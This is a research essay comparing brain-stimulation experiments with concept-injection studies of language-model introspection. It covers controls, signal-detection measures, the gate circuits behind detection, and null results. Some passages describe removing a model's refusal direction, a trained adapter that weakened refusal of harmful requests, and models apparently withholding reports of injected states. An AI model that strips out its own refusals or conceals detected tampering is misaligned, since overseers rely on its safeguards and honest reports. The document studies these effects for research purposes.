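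This design guards well against direct leakage. For the same pulses, the right answer is "faster" after a slow vibration and "slower" after a fast one, so if the current pushed the monkey towards a fixed answer, it would be wrong about half the time. To answer correctly, the monkey has to combine information from the current and the finger. Hahami and colleagues' question about which of two sentences had the stronger injection has the same advantage, because no single word is the right answer on every trial.

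Romo and colleagues pointed out that they didn't know whether the monkeys felt a flutter in their fingertips. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry argues that they probably did, since stimulating the same kind of area makes people feel sensations, and the monkeys treated current and touch interchangeably. That seems reasonable, but the most important premise comes from human subjects, who could describe what they felt.

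### Movements that never happened

In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. Weak current in the parietal cortex gave the patients a strong desire to move a hand, arm or foot, or to move their lips and talk, depending on which side of the brain was stimulated. With stronger current, they believed they had made the movement, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made the patients' mouths and limbs move, yet they firmly denied having moved.

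Patients who judged by watching their own bodies would have been right in both cases. The reports must therefore have come from something inside the brain, and they followed the parietal cortex more closely than the muscles. A plausible explanation is that the brain predicts what a planned movement will feel like, and people normally use this prediction to tell that they have moved. This would account for the errors if parietal current produces only the prediction and premotor current only the movement.

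On this account, the patients reported a real internal state but misdescribed it as a movement. But the current could also have created the belief directly, without the patients relying on a prediction. Desmurget's experiment rules out the possibility that the patients based their reports on their behaviour, but more than one internal process could still have produced those reports.

### Closing off routes in a model

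Researchers can close off routes more deliberately in a model. As a control, *Latent Introspection* stopped the injection before the model read the question. The vector then can't push the answer through the direct term α (u · v), because it isn't in the activations that produce the answer. But it can still leak into the answer by a longer route. Attention, which moves information between tokens, can fetch a trace of "bread" from the earlier tokens and turn it into the word, much as it would if the text had mentioned bread.

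A second control is to ask for the report before the model has written anything else. In one version of OWMI, Ferrara asks immediately after the intervention. In another, the model completes an ordinary task before answering. A variant of the second version hides the completed task from the model, which lets a researcher separate the effect of waiting from the effect of rereading. Asking first prevents the model from inferring the injection from its own odd sentences. It does not prevent direct leakage, which can affect even the first word of the answer.

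*Introspection in LLMs* objects to turning this control into a definition. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before its first token, and some genuine introspection might take longer, so later answers shouldn't be excluded in principle, even though they are harder to interpret. A researcher can report the first-token result as the cleanest measurement without claiming that it covers everything the model can do.

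The third control is a text-only observer like the one in OWMI. If the steered model has written "fruits and vegetables are good for me", the observer can guess what the researcher injected. The relevant figure is

advantage = accuracy of the steered model − accuracy of the observer

A weak observer makes this figure too large, and Ferrara acknowledges that the reported observer results come from the weakest kind of observer in the framework. Using an observer also adds little when the model answers in its first word, because real and sham trials then contain the same text and any observer must perform at chance.

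Comparing the steered model with an observer can't detect a leak, even if the observer is strong. In the "sad" example, the vector makes the steered model say "sad" and has no effect on the observer. The steered model therefore easily outperforms the observer, even though it hasn't examined its own state. This result shows that the information came from inside the model, but not how it got into the answer.

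### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues address this gap with two separate conditions for introspection. Privileged access requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. Second-order computation requires the model to produce the report from a representation about another of its representations, such as "my normal state has been altered" or "I was guessing".

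The re-examined label-prediction experiments fail the first condition. In one, the prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France, and the labels depended on how strongly the model represented each answer. When the labels were based on the strength of the true answer, Llama predicted the right one of three labels 46 percent of the time and Gemma 48 percent. A simple classifier given only context-free representations of two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50 percent for Llama and 57 percent for Gemma. The models could therefore have achieved their scores without access to the conflict, though this doesn't prove that they relied on the names.

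Concept injection meets the first condition by design, since the text is the same with and without the vector. Singh and colleagues argue that it doesn't meet the second. A model uses its internal states for every computation, including deciding whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would detect injections reliably and have privileged access but, like a smoke alarm, it wouldn't be introspecting.

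A model's predictions of its own behaviour can also meet only the first condition. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own answers better than another model trained on the same examples. A model might do this by rerunning much of the same computation, which gives it an advantage over outsiders but doesn't require it to represent that computation.

Other researchers defend weaker definitions. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* quotes one from Comsa and Shanahan, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. The "sad" answer could qualify, because the vector causes it and it may be accurate. The definition therefore needs to restrict which causal processes count, and choosing that restriction brings back most of the original disagreement.

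Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, define introspection as a model learning about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same or less computation. They tested this with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A model that writes a wild story can infer from the story that its temperature is high. This meets the weaker definition but not theirs, because another model could reach the same conclusion by reading the story.

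Philosophers also disagree about whether introspection requires a special inner monitor. On some accounts, people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. Singh and colleagues say their criticism isn't aimed at these views. I think this disagreement matters less than it seems for judging the injection experiments. An engineer who wants to know whether a model's reports can reveal tampering only needs the reports to be reliable and to depend on the tampering, so a mechanism as simple as a smoke alarm would be enough. Someone who takes a "yes" as evidence that the model is aware of its own states also needs the second condition.

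### Tracing the route

With an open-weight model, researchers can look for the route from an injected concept to the model's report. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of a 62-layer Gemma 3 model. Each layer consists of attention and an MLP, which transforms the information at each token separately. When they replaced the output of the layer 45 MLP with its average from runs without injection, detection fell from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. No other component had as large an effect.

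The researchers studied the MLPs using transcoders, separately trained approximations that split an MLP's work into many features. They found two groups of features, which they called gates and evidence carriers. Gates push the model towards answering "no". The top gate is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls when the researchers steer strongly in either direction. Evidence carriers come earlier in the model and respond more as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is "granite", and others to things like interjections. Together they suppress the gates, so the model stops answering "no".

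The team then changed the gates directly:

| Injection | Gate features | Trials on which the model claims detection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left alone | 39.5% |
| Yes | Reset to their values without injection | 10.1% |
| No | Set to their values under injection | Up to 25.1% |

In the last row, the model claims to detect an injection even though the researchers have altered only the gates. Resetting the gates had a smaller effect on naming. When the researchers supplied the "yes" themselves, resetting them lowered correct names only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent, so naming relies largely on routes other than the gates.

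The evidence for the carriers is weaker. Removing all of them roughly doubled the activity of the top gate, but removing the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. The top gate's activity also correlates only weakly with which concepts the model detects (r = −0.23, or about 5 percent of the variation), so the full mechanism must involve much more than this gate.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, studied the models' own attention heads rather than a transcoder, which may not match what the model computes. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a vector into one word or none, and asked it for that word's label, or "none" if there was no injection. They scored the first token of the answer, so the model had not yet written any text it could read, and no grader had to interpret a reply.

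On average, three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families picked the right word on 44 to 66 percent of injected trials, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. These figures come from the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test. False alarm rates varied widely. With one set of labels, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13 percent of 30 prompts without injection.

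The team found 32 "gate heads" in each model that influence whether it reports a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that help select the position. To test these separate roles, they combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with the injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with the injection at another. The models named the injected word from the router heads' run on 38 to 40 percent of trials and the one from the gate heads' run on 3 to 5 percent. When the team reset the gate heads to their values without injection, the models mostly answered "none", even if the router heads still carried the position.

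The two studies' findings on attention differ, since Macar and colleagues found that removing whole attention layers hardly affected detection. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Zou's models have to carry information from one injected word to the end of the prompt, and models move information between tokens through attention.

### A monitor or an anomaly detector

These circuits make the simplest leak an unlikely explanation for detection. Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on a single direction that favours "yes". They took pairs of easily detected concepts, A and B, and injected both A − B and B − A. If detection required a large enough value along one direction *d*, then

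(A − B) · d and (B − A) · d

could never both be large enough, because one is the negative of the other. Yet both injections triggered detection in 23.3 percent of pairs.

A bias can still work in both directions if it comes from weakening a "no". The top gate is active by default and loses activity whichever way the researchers push it, and many gates correspond to negative answers in general. This resembles the earlier possibility that injection merely disrupts a learned habit of denial. The circuit survives when researchers remove the model's refusal direction, so the habit isn't simply refusal, but it could be a broader tendency to answer no. It would help to measure the same gates during Lederman and Mahowald's question about Trump and the cow. If injection suppresses them just as much there, they aren't specific to reports about the model itself.

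The way the circuit developed during training is consistent with either explanation. Before post-training, Gemma reported detecting an injection on about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. In an OLMo model, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without first appeared after direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Post-training may have taught these models to recognise unusual activity, or it may have taught them to answer "no" by default, with injections interfering with that answer.

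Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change is introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria, so they reject the choice between introspection and anomaly detection. Their experiment with mixed gate and router outputs is evidence that the report isn't a direct translation of the change into words, because the answer depends on separate steps that they can manipulate independently. But a circuit that finds whichever item stands out would have the same steps. When they wrote the concept word into the list without injecting it, the models rarely picked it, but an ordinary word doesn't stand out much in a list of words. A stranger item would be a harder test.

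Tracing a route doesn't show what the signals along it represent. Macar and colleagues describe detection as recognising whether an internal state is consistent with the rest of the context, which would be closer to monitoring. A researcher could test this by injecting "bread" while the model reads about bread. The model should then report fewer injections if it compares its state with the context, and about as many if it detects large disturbances. Lederman and Mahowald ran a similar test by putting the concept word into the conversation, which raised detection in Llama. A comparison with the context should have lowered it, although a reply consisting only of "Bread" is itself odd.

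Training can also create a detector where there was none. Monkeys need thousands of practice trials to detect weak currents reliably in most visual areas. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes an experiment in which monkeys that learned to detect current at a site in primary visual cortex became worse at seeing faint images in the corresponding part of the visual field. Retraining them on images improved their vision again but made them worse at detecting the current. Practice had apparently altered how the brain used signals from that site. Training also worked in a language model. After training on this exact task, Ferrara's comparison model classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials correctly, including for directions that were not in its training data.

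The evidence so far favours an anomaly detector that post-training produced without anyone intending it. It meets the weaker causal definitions, but nothing yet shows that it meets Singh's second condition. The monkeys' bets suggest a further test. A researcher could inject a vector that sometimes spoils the model's arithmetic, then let the model either stake points on its answer or take a smaller guaranteed reward. If resetting the gates that control "I detect an injected thought" also made the model bet on its spoiled answers, the model would be using the detector's signal to judge its own work as well as to report the injection.

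## When nothing is reported

If a patient reports nothing under stimulation or a model denies an injection, researchers record a miss. A miss can have three causes. The intervention may have had no effect on later processing. It may have had an effect that never reached whatever produces the report. Or the effect may have been available to report, but the subject withheld it. Withholding needn't be deliberate. A cautious patient may not mention a faint tingle, and a model that has learned to deny having thoughts may deny an injected one too.

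In signal detection terms, d′ is zero when an effect is unavailable, however ready the subject is to say yes, whereas a withheld effect gives a d′ above zero and a strict criterion. A short run of yes-or-no trials can't separate the two. Suppose a subject has a d′ of 1.5 but says yes on only 2 percent of real trials. The corresponding false-alarm rate is about 0.02 percent, so 100 real and 100 sham trials would typically produce two hits and no false alarms, much like the results from a subject who noticed nothing. With a neutral criterion, the same subject would say yes on 77 percent of real trials and 23 percent of sham trials.

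### Silent sites

Patients notice nothing at most of the places where clinicians stimulate the cortex. Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, analysed 1,537 sites in 67 patients at Stanford, who were resting during stimulation. At 62.7 percent of the sites the patient felt nothing and nobody saw an effect such as a movement. The share of sites with an effect depended heavily on which of the brain's large networks the site belonged to:

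| Network | Sites | Sites with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor (touch and movement) | 291 | 55% |
| Visual | 182 | 52% |
| Salience | 210 | 50% |
| Dorsal attention | 71 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | 169 | 32% |
| Limbic | 195 | 24% |
| Default | 419 | 21% |

Weak current doesn't explain why patients reported nothing at some sites. When a patient noticed nothing, the team raised the current within safe limits. The highest current at these silent sites averaged 6.5 milliamps, while an average of 4.7 milliamps was enough to produce an effect at responsive sites.

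Patients gave false alarms on 11 of 116 sham trials, although one patient gave five of them. At that rate, five trials at a site would produce at least one false report 39 percent of the time. But false alarms should be about equally common in every network, so they can't explain why the share of responsive sites is more than twice as high in the somatomotor network as in the default network, or why 87 percent of the effects in the visual network were visual. The reports from the default network are less secure because they were rare and varied, as invented reports would also be.

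Fox and colleagues suggest that current delivered to a highly connected region quickly disperses along its many long-distance connections. In early sensory areas, neighbouring neurons respond to similar things, so a patch of artificial activity there resembles a natural signal. On this account, the current at a silent site either fades or produces a pattern that the rest of the brain can't use.

A site can also seem silent because the patient wasn't doing a task that would reveal the effect. Stimulating a language area may cause no sensation in a resting patient, yet stop speech if the patient is counting aloud. Some patients may also keep an experience to themselves out of embarrassment. One who did report a feeling described it as "quite erotic" and told the neurologist, "you're embarrassing me!" Recording from other electrodes during stimulation would at least show whether stimulating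 a silent site affected other parts of the brain.

### Training monkeys to notice

Monkeys can practise far longer than patients, and with enough practice they can detect current in areas where untrained subjects often can't. In *Behavioral Detection of Electrical Microstimulation in Different Cortical Visual Areas*, Murphey and Maunsell (2007) trained two monkeys to indicate which of two intervals contained the current. They stimulated five areas, from primary visual cortex (V1) to the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and found a reliable detection threshold at every site they tested. Thresholds rose only gradually across these areas, from around 6 microamps in V1 to 11 in the inferotemporal cortex, according to *Playing the electric light orchestra*.

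In the 2009 experiment with patients, Murphey and Maunsell found that the chance of detecting stimulation did depend on how early or late the area was. Training is the obvious difference between the two experiments, but the electrodes also differed. The patients' electrodes lay on the surface of the brain and carried up to several thousandths of an amp, while the monkeys' went into the cortex and carried a few millionths of an amp, which activates a much smaller group of neurons.

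Murphey and Maunsell concluded from the monkeys' thresholds that signals of similar size in any part of visual cortex "can generate percepts". The forced-choice test shows only that such signals can guide a choice, because a monkey could learn to choose correctly without seeing anything.

The training might have revealed an ability that the monkeys already had. They had learned to look for spots on a screen, so they may have felt the current but ignored it because it felt nothing like a spot. *Playing the electric light orchestra* points out that the monkeys should then have improved suddenly, once they realised that the sensation earned them juice, but they improved slowly. This is evidence against the idea, but it isn't decisive, because learning which of many faint sensations matters could also take thousands of trials.

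The training's effect on vision is better evidence. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Amy Ni and John Maunsell trained monkeys to detect currents of 6 to 10 microamps at small sites in V1. The monkeys' vision at the trained site got worse, and when it recovered, they became worse at detecting the current. The recovery makes lasting damage from the electrode unlikely. It suggests that the training changed how the brain used signals from that site, and that the site couldn't serve both tasks equally well.

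Some of the learning did carry over between sites. Each monkey missed even the strongest current more often at its first site than at later ones. This small general improvement may have come from learning what to look for.

Nobody recorded how the neurons responded to images before and after training, so the change may have happened in other areas that receive signals from V1. *Electrical Microstimulation of Visual Cerebral Cortex Elevates Psychophysical Detection Thresholds* also reports, from work with four monkeys, that stimulation can raise detection thresholds by itself, so learning may not account for every rise. Even so, training probably creates at least part of the ability to detect stimulation outside V1, whereas monkeys detect strong current in V1 with little practice. A trained subject's success therefore shows that the brain can learn to use the signal, but not that an untrained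 subject detected it and withheld the report.

### A yes that disappears in the last layers

With a model, researchers can look for a report that forms inside and never comes out. *Latent Introspection* did this with a Qwen model that has 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The user explains that concepts may be injected, and the model's reply is fixed in advance as an empty pair of brackets.
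2. While the model processes this exchange, the researchers add a concept vector at layers 21 to 42.
3. They remove the vector, and the user asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message.
4. They write the start of the answer, "The answer is", and read off the probability that the next word is "yes".

A model stores intermediate results for earlier text to avoid recomputing them. In this design, the injection can affect the answer only through those stored results. The team tested nine concepts, including cats, truth and programming, and made each vector ten times with different random seeds.

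With no further information in the prompt, the probability of a yes was 0.2 percent without injection and 0.3 percent with it, so anyone reading the model's answers would have seen only denials. The team then used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an earlier layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. A difference between injected and control trials appeared at about layer 48. Under injection, the probability of a yes approached 100 percent around layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar rise and late fall in their two larger models.

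The safer interpretation is that information about the injection survives almost to the end and then has little influence on the word the model chooses, not that the model knows about the injection and conceals it. The last layers are part of the computation that produces the answer, so a yes at layer 60 is not yet the model's conclusion. The team suggests three explanations but tested none of them: post-training may have taught the model to suppress such claims, the pretraining text may make them unlikely, or the model may fall back on "no" when a question is unusual.

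### What the prompt changes

The team next added a document to the prompt. The document described how information from earlier text reaches later computation, stated that models can introspect, and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of a yes rose to 39.9 percent with injection but only to 0.8 percent without it.

The document seems to have changed how much the stored trace affected the answer. If it had only made the model more likely to say yes, injection should have changed D, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", by about the same amount with or without the document. Based on a rough conversion of the average probabilities, injection changed D by about 0.4 without the document and about 4.4 with it.

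The false story about finetuned weights worked at least as well as the accurate description of the injection, and so did the vague question about whether a concept seemed salient. With the vague question, even meaningless Latin filler of the same length as the document raised balanced accuracy from 68 to 84 percent. The filler did little when the prompt correctly described the injection. Mentioning altered activations may trigger a learned denial that the vague question avoids. The vague question may also be easier, since a model can answer it from the concept alone.

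In Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, the same document did harm. Balanced accuracy fell from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, mostly because the probability of a yes without injection rose to 97 percent. Since balanced accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, the hit rate must have been

H = 2 × 0.379 − (1 − 0.97) = 73 percent

The injection made a yes about 50 points more likely without the document, but less likely once the document had made the model lean towards yes. Sridharan's loss of confidence would produce this pattern, with the injection pulling the answer towards the middle from either side.

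However, a loss of confidence can't fully explain the smaller Qwen's results. With the false story and the document, its balanced accuracy was 84 percent, so H was 68 points higher than F. The average probability of a yes under injection was therefore at least 68 percent, and a loss of confidence alone would not raise it above 50 percent.

A bias towards yes is harder to exclude. Injection moved the answers to easy factual questions by less than 0.2 points, but Sridharan's objection implies that answers this certain would barely move even if the bias were large. Questions that the model answers with less certainty, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a better control. Injection moved those answers by up to 25.8 points, which is less than the 39.1 points for the detection question with the document, but more than for the detection question under several other prompts. Random vectors of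 equal length hardly moved the answers to the detection question, but the team did not match them for impact.

The model could also pick the injected concept from a numbered list. The team shuffled the list between trials, so a vector that only made the model say "truth" would not have helped it choose the right number. They measured the result as mutual information, the number of bits by which a choice narrows down the concept. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would give 3.17 bits and guessing would give none. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits at layer 62. With that prompt, the model picked "programming" almost every time that concept was injected, but never picked "cats" or "bread".

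With this prompt, the model's yes-or-no answers were at chance. So the same injected concept can be available to the model when it answers one question and unavailable, or withheld, when it answers another. A researcher who has asked only one question can't conclude that the concept is unavailable in general.

### Removing refusal

If a model withholds reports because it has learned to refuse or deny certain things, weakening that habit should release them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tried this with Gemma 3. Earlier research had found a direction in activation space on which refusals depend. If *r* is that direction, scaled to length 1, researchers can remove it from the activations with

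h′ = h − (h · r) r

This leaves everything else in *h* unchanged. At strength 2, the share of injections that Gemma detected rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and the share it both detected and named rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent. False alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

The new rates correspond to a d′ of 1.8. The old d′ depends on a false-alarm rate that was too low to measure. If that rate was 1 percent, d′ was 1.1, and removing refusal made the model better at telling trials with injection from trials without. If it was 0.1 percent, d′ was already about 1.8, and the removal only made the model more likely to answer yes. In that case, most of its detections had gone unreported before the removal. Thousands of trials without injection would distinguish the two cases, as would a forced-choice test before and after the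 removal.

Some injections go unreported for a different reason. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that some of a model's representations are more reportable than others. Gemma's detection rates also range from 97 percent for "trees" to 0 percent for "monuments". Injecting a poorly detected concept tends to reduce the activity of the main gate feature, which normally pushes the model towards "no", but by less than injecting a well detected one. Injecting "monuments" resembles stimulating a brain site where the current reaches other areas but changes them too little to produce a report.

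### Training a model to notice

Researchers can also train a model on the detection task, much as Murphey and Maunsell trained their monkeys. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained a single vector and added it on every trial, leaving Gemma's weights unchanged. The researchers trained the vector on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. On the new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and the share that Gemma both detected and named rose by 54.7 points, with no false alarms.

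The added vector is the same on real and sham trials, so it can't carry any information about the injection. Any difference in the model's answers between the two kinds of trial must come from computation the model already performs. Success with the vector is therefore stronger evidence of an existing ability than success after changing the weights would be. But it doesn't show that the untrained model had already computed the answer and merely failed to report it, because shifting the activations can also let existing information reach the answer by a new route. Under the trained vector, the main gate mattered less and features in later layers mattered more, which is consistent with a new route.

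Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa did change the weights, by training a small set of additional parameters. Their best result was 95.5 percent detection and 71.2 percent correct naming on concepts not in the training data, with no false alarms. The trained models also became worse at refusing harmful requests.

This resembles the monkeys' loss of vision, and it fits the finding that removing refusal improves detection. Refusal and detection may compete, or both changes may affect a common tendency to say no. But further training can weaken refusals even when it has nothing to do with introspection. A fair comparison would include a model trained for as long on an unrelated yes-or-no task.

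### Eight models that reported nothing

Ferrara asked eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had changed, and found that none could tell real interventions from shams. The main result is an AUROC of 0.5007. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is easiest to understand by picking one real trial and one sham trial at random. It is the probability that the subject's score is higher on the real trial, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the only possible scores are yes and no,

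AUROC = ½ + (H − F) / 2

which is the same as balanced accuracy. Lindsey's result for Opus 4.1, with about 20 percent hits and no false alarms, corresponds to 0.60.

A result close to chance doesn't establish that there is no effect, because a small experiment could easily miss one. If a patient reports nothing in five stimulations of a site, the true rate of reports could still be as high as 45 percent. An equivalence test addresses this by asking how large an effect the data can rule out. The researcher chooses a margin δ and runs two tests, one of whether the AUROC could be as high as 0.5 + δ and one of whether it could be as low as 0.5 − δ. If the data reject both, the effect must be smaller than δ. Ferrara turned this around and reported the smallest margin that passes. For an estimate above 0.5, that is

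δ = (AUROC − 0.5) + z × standard error

where z depends on the required confidence. At the usual 5 percent level δ was 0.11 percentage points, and at a very strict level it was 0.15.

That bound is extremely tight, but all 11,216 pairs of trials behind it come from two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The comparison of all eight models has only 508 pairs, far too few for a similar bound on each. The bound is also tight partly because Qwen almost always answered no and Mistral almost always answered yes. If the answers had been evenly split and independent, the same number of trials would have given a margin of about 0.6 points. So the test shows very precisely that these yes-or-no answers carry almost no information, but it can't show whether the models had any information to report.

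Unusable answers are a further problem. In a broader set of tests on three models, 14.4 percent of answers were unusable after an intervention, compared with 11.1 percent after a sham. Ferrara left these trials out of the main analysis. Counting them as "no" would have changed d′ in the larger experiment from 0.004 to −0.12. Neither choice is clearly right, because an unusable answer isn't a "no", just as a patient whose speech stops under stimulation hasn't reported feeling nothing.

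### Was there anything to report?

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have found an effect. To check this, Ferrara used a positive control, a subject known to have the ability being tested. The control was the trained Qwen model described earlier, which classified every trial correctly. This shows that the scoring works and that a model of this size can learn the task. But the control's trials replaced activations with a random direction, whereas the trials that produced the 0.5007 scaled the model's existing activations up or down. A positive control with the same intervention would have been more convincing.

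Ferrara also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to recognise altered trials. At the layer of the intervention, it correctly classified 95.8 percent of new trials for Qwen and 75.0 percent for Mistral. Ferrara repeated the training 200 times with shuffled labels, and the probe never did as well. At later layers, including Mistral's last, the probe made no mistakes on 48 new examples.

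So the interventions did have a lasting effect. Ferrara concludes that the failure lies in the path from internal state to verbal report. This is right but incomplete. A probe is a detector that the researcher has trained, much as the monkeys were trained over thousands of trials, so it shows only that someone who knew what to look for could find the change. It doesn't show that the model itself could use the change, so we can't tell from a probe whether the effect was unavailable to the model or the model withheld it.

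Qwen's stated confidence is the best hint that some of the information was available. On all 190 usable trials, the model answered that nothing had changed, but its confidence averaged 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 after an intervention. Confidence alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the highest of eight such results, so it probably overstates the effect a little. The intervention could also have lowered the stated confidence directly, without the model detecting any change. Asking the model for its confidence in an unrelated fact under the same intervention would test this.

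### Why the studies disagree

The hit and false-alarm rates from the other studies can be converted to AUROC with the formula above:

| Model | Parameters | Intervention | Prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not public | Named concept | Mentions injected thoughts | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | Named concept, strength 2 | Mentions injected thoughts | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3, refusal removed | 27 billion | Named concept, strength 2 | Mentions injected thoughts | 0.78 |
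| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 billion | Named concept, removed before the question | Mentions injected thoughts | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 billion | Named concept, removed before the question | Adds the document | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 and Mistral | 7 billion | Scaled activations | Asks whether computation changed | 0.50 |

The positive results come from larger models, but size can't be the only reason. Much smaller models have succeeded in forced-choice tests, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen went from chance to 0.70 when only the prompt changed.

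The type of intervention probably matters a great deal. Ferrara mostly scaled, removed or weakened parts of the existing computation, whereas concept injection adds something to it. Some of the eight models reacted when Ferrara added a random direction as a control. The GLM model reported a change on 38 percent of those trials, compared with 7 percent after the targeted intervention and about 5 percent after a sham. If the random-direction trials were treated as the real trials, the AUROC would be about 0.67. Ferrara suggests that this may be a yes-bias or a response to general disturbance. Even so, the null result applies to particular interventions, not to every change to a model's activations.

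Ferrara's setup may also have hidden weak signals. The models had to answer in a fixed data format, and in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma, though not in a much larger Qwen. Ferrara also had the models always choose the most likely next token. With only yes and no as options, an injection that raises the probability of yes from 1 to 40 percent would still leave the answer at no.

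A researcher could test these differences one at a time by injecting named concepts into the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen and Mistral models, first with Ferrara's questions and answer format, then with the prompts from *Latent Introspection*. Each time, the researcher would record the probability of a yes. If the signal appears with Ferrara's questions and format, these models fail to report some kinds of change but not others. If it appears only with the new prompts, the information was also present under Ferrara's, but those questions didn't elicit it.

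## Which controls carry over, and a protocol that uses them

Most of the controls in stimulation research have some equivalent for language models, but about half of them need changes first.

| Control | With patients or volunteers | With models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham trials | 0 milliamps, mixed in at random | The same prompt without the vector | Carries over |
| Hiding the condition | Silent settings, staff out of sight | Identical text on real and sham trials | Carries over |
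| Blind scoring | A transcriber who doesn't know the settings | A grader who doesn't know the condition | Carries over |
| Varied expectations | True or false information about the current | Several prompts, each with and without injection | Carries over |
| Outside observers | People who only read about the situation | An uninjected copy that reads the transcript | Carries over |
| Forced choice | Which interval had the current? | Which sentence had the vector? Which one stands out? | Needs changing |
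| Check for a yes-bias | Silent sites at the same current | Unrelated questions under injection | Needs changing |
| Comparison intervention | The same current at another site | An impact-matched random vector, or another concept | Needs changing |
| Damaged trials | Drop trials with after-discharges | Count incoherent answers as a separate outcome | Needs changing |
| Test of source | A faint recorded voice on a sham trial | A passage that brings up the concept | Needs changing |
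| Imitation side effects | A sham coil that clicks and taps | None needed | No counterpart |
| A familiar state | Current that brings on the patient's usual seizure aura | None yet | No counterpart |

Most of the changes are needed because a steering vector acts on the same network that writes the answer.

### Differences between patients and models

A patient remembers earlier trials and gets tired, so no sham trial repeats a real one exactly. Researchers can reset a model and run the same text with and without the steering vector, so every steered run has an exactly matched sham control.

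Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used pairs of this kind to study a "pain direction", a steering vector that other researchers had found by contrasting descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and similar states. Ferrara added the vector while Llama and Qwen models did neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. Each model answered twice about the same transcript, once with the vector re-applied to the transcript and once with no vector, so the altered text alone could not explain a difference between the answers. In one condition, Llama reported a change with the vector but not without it in 8 of 120 pairs, and no pair showed the reverse. If the vector had no effect, the chance of all eight disagreements going this way would be 1 in 256.

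The software limits how closely the twins can match. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found that some reruns didn't reproduce the saved activations closely enough, and that the results depended on how the software computed attention. Both runs in a pair should therefore use the same software and, ideally, the same hardware.

Participants in brain stimulation studies may guess from an itching scalp that the current is on. A model has no such cue, but its training data may include descriptions of the experiment. Researchers can ask it in a separate conversation what it knows about injected thoughts, and can test it with new wording as well as the published prompt. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent of 50 trials, but only two answers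 pointed to the injected concept. The evidence is therefore much weaker when the prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts.

Researchers also have to infer what a vector represents. With the pain vector at its usual strength, nine out of ten completions of a text ending "I feel:" contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". None of 160 completions, under any vector or strength, mentioned physical pain. If the vector mainly represents something like guilt, a model that reported guilt would be right, but Ferrara's only answer options were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. The lack of a guilt option can't explain the whole result, because the models seldom reported any change.

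A vector can also push activations outside their normal range. In one of Rubin's main settings, the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation. If the two are at right angles, the sum is √17, or about 4.1, times as long as the original activation, and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.24. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that such interventions can switch on "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive in normal use. A report produced by a hidden pathway would be weak evidence of how the model reports its ordinary states.

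To check for this, researchers can compare the change in activations with their natural variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how much Gemma 3's activations at the same position in the text normally vary across 3,000 trials. The interventions moved activations about equally far from normal at two neighbouring positions, but affected the model's stated confidence very differently. General disruption would probably have had similar effects at both positions.

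Brain stimulation has this problem too, since 50 pulses a second don't imitate normal activity. But a patient can sometimes recognise the result.

### In place of an aura

Many people with epilepsy have an aura, such as a wave of fear or a strange smell, at the start of a seizure. They have usually described it to doctors long before anyone places an electrode. If electrical stimulation brings on the same feeling, clinicians can compare the new report with the old description, which may be imperfect but which the current can't have caused.

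Researchers have no such description of an injected thought, because the model has probably never been in that state outside the experiment. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) classifies introspection research partly by whether the reported state is natural. Natural states are the obvious place to find an anchor.

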